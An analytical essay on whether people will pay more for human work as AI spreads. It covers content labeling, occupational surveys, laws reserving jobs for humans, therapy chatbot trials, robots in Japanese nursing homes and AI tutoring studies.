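Books and pictures are labeled less consistently. Economy for Everyone's *Content Flood and the Gate Shift* says that books from Amazon's self-publishing service carry no AI label visible to shoppers. According to WordDisk, the spread of AI-made books led the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, to create its own label. Users of Pinterest, an image-sharing site, can filter out AI content in some categories. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* says that brands selling clothes, cookware and beauty products now advertise their content as human-made.

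These efforts have little legal support. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, in the Virginia Law Review, notes that the law has never required creators to disclose exactly how they produced a work, and that an author can use a ghostwriter without telling readers. The European Union's AI Act requires some labeling, but ProMarket points out that a song with AI-generated lyrics or backing needs no label if a human keeps final control. Listeners who object to AI lyrics may therefore buy them unknowingly.

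The Velvet Sundown, an AI music act, appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and attracted more than 850,000 monthly listeners, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025). In July, someone claiming to be its creator told Rolling Stone that it was entirely AI-generated. Many listeners probably thought they were hearing people, so the audience figure doesn't show that they didn't care whether people made the music.

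Some sellers want a real person's name on machine-made work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Cylon Problem and Informational Power* describes a dispute at the American newspaper company McClatchy, which wanted to put reporters' bylines on AI-generated articles. One executive said human bylines would show "authority" to Google and help the articles rank higher in search results. The company therefore stood to gain from a human name even if no reader would pay more for one. Journalists at several of its papers responded with a byline strike, arguing that using this material damaged readers' trust.

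Sellers will be more tempted to lie about how a work was made if buyers pay much more for human work. Goldberg and Lam trust the labels on the stock-image site because all images there cost the same, so a dishonest seller had little to gain and risked losing an account and every image in it. An illustrator who could charge twice as much for handmade work would have a much stronger reason to lie, and a buyer of a finished picture can't watch it being made the way a concert audience can watch a musician play.

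Stricter checks would catch more cheats but could also hurt honest makers. ProMarket reports that the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel in March 2026 after concerns that AI had helped to write it. If a publisher relied on a faulty detector, a writer who had used no AI could lose a contract in the same way. A musician wrongly flagged by a streaming service might stay in the catalogue but lose some listeners' interest, since Wu and Holmes found that an AI label makes human music less appealing too.

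## Which jobs do people, and the law, want kept for humans?

Most Americans would accept machines in most occupations if the machines did the work better and more cheaply. They strongly object to machines doing a small group of jobs, especially those of clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Some laws also reserve work for people, but they don't always cover the jobs that people most want protected. The reasons for these laws often include safety or the interests of existing workers as much as customers' preferences.

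### What the public would hand over

People may object to AI in a job because they think it would do the job badly, or because they think using it there is wrong in itself. Only the first objection should fade as AI improves. To separate the two, Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated ten occupations, so each occupation received about 25 ratings.

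*Morally Repugnant AI?*, a set of seminar slides by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), describes the questions put to participants. Participants read an occupation's official title and description and said whether AI, with its current capabilities, should assist the workers or take over their core tasks. They then answered again for an imagined AI that did those tasks better than people and for much less money.

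A majority supported automation in 30% of occupations (about 280) with current AI, and in 58% (about 550) with the better and cheaper AI. The second scenario is a stricter test of the preference for human workers than the substitution test, because anyone who still wanted a person was choosing worse work at a higher price.

Friis and Riley used a moral repugnance scale to measure objections of principle to automating jobs. Participants responded to seven statements, one of which was that machines should never do the job, however good AI gets. The researchers averaged each person's answers into a score from 1 to 7. Clergy scored highest (5.91), followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges and similar hearing officers (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored lowest (2.17), and biostatisticians were near the bottom (2.54), so people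 don't object only to automating work that takes long training.

Friis and Riley counted AI in an occupation as repugnant only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average score was above 4, the midpoint of the scale. About 12% of occupations, or roughly 110, met this standard. If none of these also had majority support for automation, about 30% of occupations fall between the two groups. Most people would not automate the occupations in between even if AI were better and cheaper, but people do not clearly find the idea repugnant either.

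The 12% depends partly on the size of the survey. With only about 25 raters per occupation, the confidence intervals are wide, and a larger survey would probably place some of the undecided occupations in the repugnant group and rule others out. The gap between clergy and childcare workers is also far too small to rank them.

Public acceptance of AI doesn't always match its abilities. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, cites school psychologists and fraud examiners as occupations where AI is capable but people reject it. For cashiers and conveyor operators, people would accept more automation than AI can yet provide.

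Occupations that people resist automating tend to pay more and employ disproportionate numbers of White people and women. Friis and Riley conclude that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women. These are averages, and childcare is an exception because it pays poorly. The resistance will protect these workers only if it affects what people buy or what legislatures forbid.

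These objections may not affect what people buy. Participants were judging what should happen in society, often in jobs whose services they never use. Someone who never goes to church can find an AI priest repugnant without helping to keep a human priest employed. Some participants may have been thinking of the workers who would lose their jobs. In Abel and Johnson's story experiment, stated support for human writing didn't lead to higher offers.

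Attitudes also differ by age. In Boston University's *Survey* (2022), published two months before ChatGPT came out, Americans aged 18 to 34 were more receptive than those aged 55 or older, by more than 30 percentage points, to AI replacing trial judges, religious leaders, journalists and hiring managers. A single survey can't show whether young people will keep these views as they age. If they do, opposition to AI judges and clergy will weaken as generations pass, but it may not if people come to value human contact more as they get older.

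People may also accept AI for some tasks within an occupation but not others. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals how they use generative AI. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture. A marketer would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to create an entire show poster. A single rating for "lecturer" or "marketer" doesn't show these distinctions.

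### What workers and users would hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 individual tasks that people do on computers, creating a database called WORKBank. After thinking about job security and how much they enjoyed a task, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want AI to do it for them completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46% of tasks overall, but for only 17% in arts, design and media.

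These workers sell the work rather than buy it, so their reluctance doesn't show that customers want a person. They were somewhat less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose loss might put them out of work. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly considered human involvement essential, but readers may disagree.

The workers rarely mentioned the human touch. When the researchers asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of that group, 45% doubted AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% (under 5% of all the workers) said AI lacked human qualities. That last share would probably be higher if the survey had included bedside care and other work not done on a computer.

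For almost half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Some of this gap may come from a preference for human work. But workers may also have known about difficulties in their jobs that the experts missed, or may not have known how capable AI was when the survey ran in early 2025.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, put similar questions to people as users of AI. Each of 289 American adults rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, by how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from none (0) to all of it (4). Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support the lowest, at 1.51. For mental health tasks, 32% of answers were "none", compared with 10% for travel.

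This fits the high repugnance score for therapists, but it doesn't show how much of the reluctance is a matter of principle. Participants also trusted AI least in mental health, so some of them may have expected it to do a poor job.

After the researchers adjusted for trust, general attitude to AI, age, income and several other factors, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than people who hadn't, by about 0.16 points on the five-level scale. The survey measured use and preferences at the same time, so it can't show whether using AI changed people's minds, or whether today's objections will disappear as more people try it.

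People's preferences may have influenced their use of AI, since someone who never minded letting a machine plan a holiday is more likely to have tried it. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes supporting research by de Mello and colleagues. People whose moral opposition to AI was one standard deviation stronger used AI 42% less, and the researchers had measured the opposition up to 573 days before the use. The timing doesn't prove that the opposition reduced use, since something else about these people could have caused both.

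Dislike of a task could also explain the result in the delegation survey. A person who hates booking flights has a reason both to try AI for it and to want it fully automated. The comparison group, people who had not used AI for a task, also includes those who had never done the task at all.

The 0.16 could be too small. If using AI makes people trust it, and trust makes them want more automation, then comparing people with equal trust removes part of the effect of use. A better test would be to give a random half of a group an AI tool for some task and ask everyone about their preferences before and some months after. Everyone in the survey had used AI before, so a new study would also need people who hadn't.

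### Scoring occupations by their human content

Other researchers score occupations by how much they depend on human qualities. The best-known score is the EPOCH index, developed by Loaiza and Rigobon (2025) at MIT. EPOCH stands for empathy, presence, opinion (including judgement and ethics), creativity and hope (including vision and leadership).

MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings* describes how Loaiza and Rigobon took about 19,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and grouped similar ones into 750 clusters. They gave each cluster separate scores for the risk that AI would replace workers, AI's potential to make workers more productive, and the tasks' reliance on EPOCH capabilities. They then compared the scores with changes in US employment between 2016 and 2024.

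All five capabilities were associated with employment growth, hope most strongly and opinion second. If customers' desire for human contact were driving the growth, empathy and presence would be more likely to have the strongest associations. Loaiza links the result partly to the large number of senior managers in decision-making roles. Most of the period also came before generative AI was widely available, so the growth is weak evidence of which jobs survive competition from it.

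The index measures what AI supposedly can't do, so a high score mostly means that the work is thought to be technically hard for AI. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that the index depends on a good analysis of AI's capabilities, which nobody yet has. Better AI could lower an occupation's score without any change in what its customers want.

Some of the capabilities are closer to what buyers may value for its own sake. The current list, in Rigobon's *The EPOCH of AI* (2026), puts genuineness under empathy and physical presence under presence. A patient might pay for either even if it didn't improve the treatment. But the list also includes curiosity and causal reasoning, which most customers value only for the results they produce.

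Technical difficulty and human contact are hard to separate because they often occur in the same tasks. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks. The workers associated emotional awareness, relationships and meeting people in person with the tasks that AI was least likely to affect.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, revised November 2026) combines several kinds of protection from automation in one rating. Three language models rated each part of a job on whether people keep an advantage because it needs physical presence, trust between people, legal authority or expert judgement that is hard to put into words. This rating makes up a third of each occupation's AI exposure score, which measures how much of its work AI can do. The other two thirds cover how much time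 AI could save and how much of the work it could complete alone.

Such a score may help predict which jobs AI will affect, but it can't identify relational work. Dishwashers and roofers were among the occupations whose exposure rose least as AI advanced, even though few diners care whether a person washes their plates.

*When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for companies deciding which roles to automate, comes closer by asking whether customers expect a human. But the answer counts for only 40% of its relational score. The other 60% depends on the type of contact, from none (0) through phone (0.5) to in person (1). Before rescaling, a face-to-face job in which customers don't expect a human therefore scores 0.68, higher than the 0.62 for a telephone helpline whose callers do expect one. Callers may also expect a human only because they have always got one, and may not be willing to pay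 for one.

### Laws that require a person

Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect when the governor signed it on August 1, 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy in the state. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate with clients in a therapeutic way, which includes offering empathy or reassurance. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

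Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records. AI can also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The client must consent in writing before a therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session.

Customers' preferences can't fully explain the Act. A labeling rule would be enough for clients who want a human therapist, but the ban applies even to clients who would choose AI and consent to it. The Act also doesn't simply turn the public's strongest objections into law. It exempts religious counseling, so a minister may use AI in ways that a therapist may not, even though clergy had the highest repugnance score of any occupation. Respect for religious freedom may be the reason for the exemption.

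Safety was the main public argument for the Act. In *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state's licensing department (IDFPR) cited a report of a therapy chatbot that recommended methamphetamine to a fictional former addict. But a law concerned only with safety could allow an AI that had passed clinical tests. The Act has no procedure for this, so even if a trial found an AI as safe and effective as a therapist, the legislature would have to change the law before anyone could offer it as therapy.

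The department's announcement also said the law would protect the jobs of the state's "thousands of qualified behavioral health providers", and credited the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers with helping to develop it. The Act benefits those providers because they can use AI to cut their paperwork, while AI companies can't compete with them for clients. The safety concerns may still be sincere, and both chambers passed the bill unanimously. But the law would be weak evidence that clients will pay more for a human.

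The Act also doesn't guarantee therapists any work. It exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so people may be able to legally discuss their troubles with a general-purpose chatbot instead of seeing a therapist.

Oregon has taken a narrower approach to nursing. House Bill 2748, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, bars AI and other nonhuman entities from using professional titles such as "registered nurse". The bill itself doesn't stop a hospital from giving a machine some of a nurse's tasks. It fits a preference for humans better than the other laws do, because it makes human nurses easier to identify for patients who want one, without taking the choice away from everybody else. It also prevents dangerous confusion about who is a nurse and protects a title that nurses have worked to earn.

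California's Assembly Bill 2370, passed in 2024, requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications for faculty. Physical safety is a less likely reason here than in therapy. The rule protects a role for qualified teachers and may also protect the quality of courses. Students get a human in charge whether or not they would pay extra for one, but the rule doesn't determine how much of the teaching that person does, so a college could comply and still give students less time with a teacher.

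Courts are different because they have no single customer. A ruling binds both sides, even if only one of them would accept a machine judge. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk. Its preamble says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". This position reflects beliefs about legitimacy and fair treatment more than anyone's willingness to pay, and it fits the high repugnance score for administrative law judges.

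The preamble guides how courts read the Act but is not an enforceable ban. Even a binding rule that a human must decide would not set the number of judges. If software prepared each case and drafted the ruling, one judge might sign off on work that now occupies several.

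## Do patients and older people need a human carer or therapist?

Care combines several kinds of work. A hospital nurse helps diagnose and treat patients, lifts and washes them, watches for signs of trouble and gives them attention. People show the clearest preference for a human when they want attention from someone who cares about them. Humans do much of the other work because machines can't yet do it well or safely enough.

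The physical and social parts of care are hard to separate in practice. A carer may chat with someone while helping them dress, so a machine that took over the dressing could also end the conversation, unless the carer found another time for it.

### Diagnosis and treatment

Most patients want the right diagnosis and a treatment that works, and they value a human doctor mainly as a way to get both. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an earlier study in which medical professionals compared doctors' and an AI's answers to questions from an online forum, without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI's answers in 78.6% of 585 cases and found them more empathetic.

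*The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a harsher test. Sixteen physicians reviewed 888 chatbot answers to the kind of questions patients ask, and judged between 21.6% and 43.2% of them problematic, depending on the model. The test included GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. If patients stay with a doctor because they fear a chatbot's mistakes, better models could remove that reason.

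Patients may also trust the same advice less when they think it came from a machine. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which 1,050 people rated medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI or both together. The human label raised ratings of reliability and empathy by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the AI label. Advice labeled as joint work was rated no better than advice labeled as AI.

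These people expected worse advice from the AI, so the difference in reliability doesn't show a human premium. The difference in empathy comes closer to showing one, because some patients want sympathy as well as an answer.

### Comfort from a person or a machine

In 2024 Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave each of them a reply from a person or an AI, sometimes with a false label saying which. As Wenger and colleagues describe it, the AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but replies of either kind got lower ratings when people thought an AI had written them. These effects roughly cancelled out, and according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by a person and an AI when the labels were accurate.

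The clearest test of the label is *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025). In nine studies, 6,282 people read AI-written replies, some of which were labelled as human-written. People found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This fits Susskind's distinction between understanding a feeling and sharing it, since people seem readier to believe that a machine can understand a feeling than share it.

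Participants also chose humans when they wanted emotional engagement. ScienceBlog reports that they would wait days or even weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from an AI. This is stronger evidence of their preference than a rating, because it involves a sacrifice. But waiting is harder for people who need help urgently, and someone who can't sleep for worry may not be willing to wait days for a reply.

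Wenger and colleagues studied whether people choose a human or an AI when neither involves a wait. In their first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 distressing situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had just died. Each time, they chose between a deck of cards marked "human" and one marked "AI", then read a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human 57% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies almost 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale.

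A second study, with 196 students, had similar results. In a third, the human replies came from people selected for writing with empathy, some of them trained crisis responders. Participants chose the human 62% of the time, and the AI's lead in the ratings shrank to about 0.2 points. In a fourth study, which used situations from participants' own lives, they also preferred human replies.

These choices show that many people will accept a somewhat worse reply if it comes from a person, but not how much they would pay for it. Both decks were free and gave instant replies, and about four in ten choices still went to the AI. If the human replies had cost money, more people would presumably have chosen the AI. But some participants may have switched decks out of curiosity, which would make the preference for humans look weaker than it is.

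*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that people rated relationship advice by an AI above advice by humans, whichever author the label named. But 31% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have taken in the label. People may also judge relationship advice more by whether it would solve their problem than by whether its author cared.

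### Why the same words can help less

*Why Your Brain Doesn't Trust Robot Hugs* (2026) summarizes an argument by the psychologist Anat Perry, who led the label experiments, that empathy signals where someone stands in another person's social world. A friend who says "I'm so sorry" after a funeral will probably also phone the next week. A chatbot would say the same to anyone, so its words are poor evidence that anybody will help later.

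If Perry is right, the premium should be larger for a carer who visits every week than for a stranger who writes one message. The humans in Wenger and colleagues' studies were strangers whom participants would never meet, so the studies may understate the preference for a familiar carer. But some clients may discount a therapist's sympathy because they are paying for it. An experiment could test both ideas by offering people the same words from a volunteer, a paid stranger and a paid carer who will return the next week.

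Perceived effort is a less convincing explanation for why people value human sympathy, because participants in the first two studies by Wenger and colleagues thought the AI's replies showed more effort than the human ones. In the second study, however, apparent effort raised the ratings of human replies more than those of AI replies. People may care about effort mostly when they believe somebody chose to make it.

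This creates a problem for human carers who use AI to help them write. *Human 2.0?* describes a randomized trial in which AI suggestions helped people respond with more empathy to others seeking emotional support, especially responders who had found this difficult. But Rubin and colleagues report that participants in the label experiments found a reply labelled "human" less supportive when they suspected that an AI had helped write it. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry warns that messages may seem less sincere as people start to assume that AI wrote all of them. This suspicion is less of a problem for therapists who meet their clients in person than for those who offer support by text.

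Some of the benefit of being listened to may not depend on the listener. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and felt better afterwards whether they believed they were talking to a person or a machine. Someone who mainly needs to put a worry into words may therefore get what they need from a chatbot.

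### What the therapy trials found

Therapy is both a treatment and a form of attention, and most trials measure only whether the treatment works. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on 210 adults with depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot was given to 106 of them for four weeks with daily prompts, and they could keep using it for another four. The other 104 went on a waiting list.

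Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions among Therabot users of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms, and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. These percentages compare users with themselves before the trial, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Users also improved significantly more than people on the waiting list, which shows that Therabot is better than nothing but not how it compares with a therapist.

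Therabot users also reported a "therapeutic alliance" (trust and collaboration with the therapy provider) about as strong as outpatients report with human therapists. If patients can form this bond with a machine, therapy depends less on a human than it seems to. But people who would never confide in a machine had little reason to join the trial, so the result may not hold for patients in general.

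A larger trial, reported by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot called Kai, human-led face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. The treatments lasted 12 weeks. The anxiety scale runs to 21 and the depression scale to 27, and higher scores mean worse symptoms.

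| | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, before and after | 7.2 → 6.3 | 7.5 → 8.7 | 7.5 → 8.7 |
| Depression, before and after | 7.6 → 6.7 | 8.2 → 7.9 | 7.9 → 8.9 |
| Initially in the clinical range for anxiety, below it afterwards | 56.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Completed the follow-up three months later | 65% | 65% | 64% |

Kai reduced anxiety much more than group therapy did. The difference in depression was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. Kai had no clear effect on symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

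Anxiety rose by the same amount in students who had group therapy as in students who had no treatment, so Kai beat a treatment that wasn't working for anxiety. Students could also use Kai whenever they felt anxious, while the groups met once a week. Comparing Kai with one-to-one therapy from a good therapist would be a harder test.

Students' behaviour doesn't clearly favour either option. By the last week, 61% of Kai's users were still active, while students in group therapy attended an average of 10.3 of their 12 sessions. Yet 76% of the Kai group wanted to continue, compared with 58% of the therapy group, some of whom struggled to find time for the meetings and travel. A fixed appointment with other people may keep students coming even when they would prefer the convenience of an app.

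Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, report nearly identical results for 995 students. The design is also very similar, so this appears to be the same trial and shouldn't count as a second success.

A smaller Chinese trial compared human and AI therapy when patients believed that both were AI. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, assigned 90 anxious young adults to a chatbot, a trained student counsellor or no treatment for four weeks. The researchers told everyone in treatment that their therapist was an AI, including those typing to a counsellor. Neither treatment reduced anxiety significantly more than no treatment did, but people who had unknowingly talked to a counsellor felt they had benefited more than chatbot users did.

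Participants didn't know that any of the guidance came from a human, so that difference can't be a human premium. The counsellors must have done something better, and participants described their guidance as more flexible and personal. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so current models might close the gap. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that more recent chatbots showed remarkable empathy but still struggled to adapt specific techniques to each person. If so, the obstacle is partly technical skill, and improving that is easier than changing patients' beliefs about whether a machine cares.

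Other results are less encouraging for chatbots. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a chatbot didn't reduce their anxiety or depression over a year, though they may not have used it much. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of trials that found a modest reduction in symptoms of depression, but the trials were too weak to show whether the AI caused it.

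People often drop out of these trials, even short ones. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), which tested a single session with a chatbot, 33% of the 254 participants didn't complete a questionnaire a week later. Dropout was similar with and without the chatbot, which makes a biased comparison less likely but doesn't rule it out, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

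### Who watches the chatbot?

The trials also had human oversight. Therabot's staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. In the Israeli trial, software flagged possible signs of acute distress and licensed clinicians reviewed them.

This is skilled work, but it needs far fewer people than therapy does. Therabot's 106 users each spent about as long with it as they would in eight therapy sessions. The trial had 28 interventions, and at that rate 1,000 users would need about 260, compared with 8,000 therapy sessions. Staff would also have to review conversations to find the ones that needed attention.

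Most users would never meet the supervisor, so they would have little reason to value that person except for safety. A reliable enough machine could do the supervisor's job without making the service feel less human. Supervision may therefore protect some clinicians' jobs for a while, but it is weak evidence that users have a lasting preference for people.

### Do chatbots replace therapists or nothing at all?

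Many people who say they want therapists to be human also seem willing to confide in a machine. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a research review, notes that more people are turning to AI for emotional support. Shoshani and colleagues cite a 2025 Deloitte survey in which 85% of generative AI users had used it for personal purposes. Many had discussed relationships or their emotional well-being, and some treated chatbots as companions or counsellors. The 85% covers all personal uses, so the share seeking emotional support must be lower.

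Someone can believe that therapists should be human and still talk to a chatbot because they can't find or afford a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, says nothing replaces in-person care but there are far too few providers. According to Dartmouth, the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Almost 75% of the people assigned to Therabot were receiving no medication or other therapy.

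For those people, the chatbot mostly didn't replace anything. But the trial recruited volunteers through online advertisements, so the figure may not apply to everyone who uses a chatbot for support. The Israeli trial can't settle the question either, because it excluded students already in psychotherapy. A better study would follow people who are about to look for a therapist, give half of them a good chatbot, and count how many in each half still book an appointment.

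The shortage gives therapists some protection while it lasts. Suppose a therapist has room for 50 clients and there are 1,600 potential patients. Even if nine in ten of them settled for a chatbot, 160 would remain. But many of the 1,600 don't think they need treatment or can't pay for it. If only 100 would book a therapist, and 60 of them switched to a chatbot, the therapist would have 10 empty places.

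Institutions that pay for therapy also help decide whether a human provides it. A university that pays for group therapy might read the Israeli results and buy a chatbot for its students instead, even if some of them would rather meet in person. An insurer could do the same where the law allows it. A patient's preference for a human then protects the therapist's job only if the patient can pay privately or persuade the institution to keep paying. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the Israeli researchers see a more limited role for AI, as an addition to existing care or an early form of help.

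Some people may prefer a machine for the most private conversations. Jacobson thinks people felt comfortable with Therabot because it wouldn't judge them. Therabot use also rose at difficult times, such as the middle of the night, when few therapists are available. For someone ashamed of a drinking problem, the human premium could be negative, at least until they feel ready to tell a person.

Unlike therapy, companionship is something people usually get without paying. In the Israeli trial, the loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week with Kai, compared with 61 minutes for the least lonely. Time with a chatbot may replace time alone or with a friend, but it rarely replaces anyone's paid work. Shoshani and colleagues warn that relying on AI could discourage people from building human relationships, which would be a serious loss but would not appear in employment figures. Paid carers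 have more at stake, because company is part of what they provide to older people who live alone.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The best evidence on physical care and supervision comes from Japan, because its nursing homes adopted robots early. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 homes in 2017, when 26% used at least one robot. About 15% had monitoring robots, which detect when a resident falls or gets out of bed. Nearly 8% had robots that help staff lift people, and 5% had robots that help residents move, wash or use the toilet. Fewer than 3% had robots meant for conversation and comfort.

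Homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in ways that also affect staffing. For example, a home may buy robots because it can't find enough workers, which would make robots look as if they reduce staff. To get around this, the researchers used the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidize. Homes in prefectures that planned to subsidize more robots were more likely to have them, and the researchers argue that these plans had little to do with local staffing problems.

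On this method, robots increased total staff by about 26%, care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%. All of the increase came from workers on temporary, part-time or other flexible contracts. The number of care workers on such contracts roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. The estimates for regular employees were negative but could easily be due to chance. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

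These are counts of people, and the study has no data on hours. A home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time carers would appear to have gained a worker. The researchers accept that the total amount of work may not have changed. Homes would also have struggled to pay for a quarter more hours, since they were nearly full, the government fixed their prices, and robots had no significant effect on their revenue growth. The safest conclusion is that early robots didn't cause large job losses.

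In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston followed homes between 2020 and 2022. As robots took over more of some tasks, carers shifted towards "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers. But homes with mobility robots had more falls, possibly because frail residents had trouble using them. These are associations, and well-run homes may have been more likely to buy robots.

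None of this shows that residents would pay more for human care. The homes kept their staff mainly because they still needed them. Robots in 2017 could do only narrow tasks, and Japan was so short of carers that the ratio of job offers to applicants was about twice the national average. Prices couldn't show whether residents would pay more either, because they were the same in every home.

Opinions about particular tasks are a little more informative. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which nursing staff welcomed robots for heavy lifting but worried about giving them intimate work, such as bathing, feeding and emotional support. Family carers in Hungary had similar views. But neither group was receiving the care. Feeding robots have let some patients eat more independently, and someone who hates being spoon-fed may prefer a machine they control.

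Supervision by a person can also give residents company. In a Japanese government survey, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced how often they visited residents' rooms. When a sensor replaces a visit, a resident who is awake and lonely may lose the only conversation of the night, though one who is asleep loses nothing.

By 2026, care robots were fairly common in Japan, but few other countries used them widely in long-term care. Newer systems combine monitoring with AI, help people with dementia, or organize the work of a whole care home. Robots have also created work for staff, who have to fix technical problems and help residents use them. More capable machines could reduce that work and take on more of the physical care, so the Japanese results from 2017 may be a poor guide to the next decade.

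Whoever controls the budget will largely decide what happens to the time that robots save. A home could give residents more attention, or it could hire fewer carers, whose pay is low but still a large cost. Japanese law requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, which is 20 for a home with 60 residents. Long-stay homes in the 2017 study had about one for every 1.2 residents, or 50 in a home of that size. Allowing for part-time staff, many homes could still legally cut many jobs, even if residents wanted the carers to stay.

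## Do learners need a human teacher?

Teachers explain things, correct mistakes, look after children and get students to work. A good teacher also knows each student and notices when one is trying. AI can now do much of the explaining and correcting about as well as a person, at least in short lessons for people who are willing to learn. It is much worse at getting children to work, and it can't look after them. Some students want a person to read what they write, but there is little evidence of how much families would pay for that.

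Most families don't pay teachers directly, because taxpayers fund state schools. Parents can't replace a teacher with a cheaper machine and keep the savings, so the number of teachers in these schools is weak evidence of the human premium.

### Explaining and correcting

In the best-known trial, run in a Harvard physics course in 2023, 194 undergraduates learned one topic in class and another from an AI tutor (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*). They learned more from the AI, and in less time. Shimabukuro (2025) reports median test scores of 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, and an effect of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a teaching experiment.

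The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together and got feedback instead of listening to a lecture. But the AI taught one student at a time while the instructors taught a whole class, so the trial doesn't show that AI beats a human tutor. The AI also depended on human teachers. The public broadcaster KQED reports that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had planned to use in class, and that he doesn't argue for replacing professors.

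*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors. The researchers tested 2,383 adults, mostly students, on questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Each person then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, on a video call with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, before taking a second test with new questions.

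People with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than people who watched videos, or roughly two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did better than AI by 0.6 points, a gap small enough to meet the study's standard for equivalence. For verbal questions alone, the results were too uncertain to establish equivalence.

The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session to run, while an hour with a human tutor typically cost $75. A student who expected equal results and could buy the AI at cost would choose the person only if they were willing to pay a human premium of almost $75 an hour. However, the published costs imply that the "equivalent" results were average gains of about 13 points with that AI and 16 with human tutors, before any adjustment for starting scores.

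The participants were also unusually easy to teach. They were adults paid to take part, and the researchers excluded sessions in which people made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs. Those exclusions make sense in a test of teaching, but they remove the students who most need somebody to keep them working. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure how much people remembered later.

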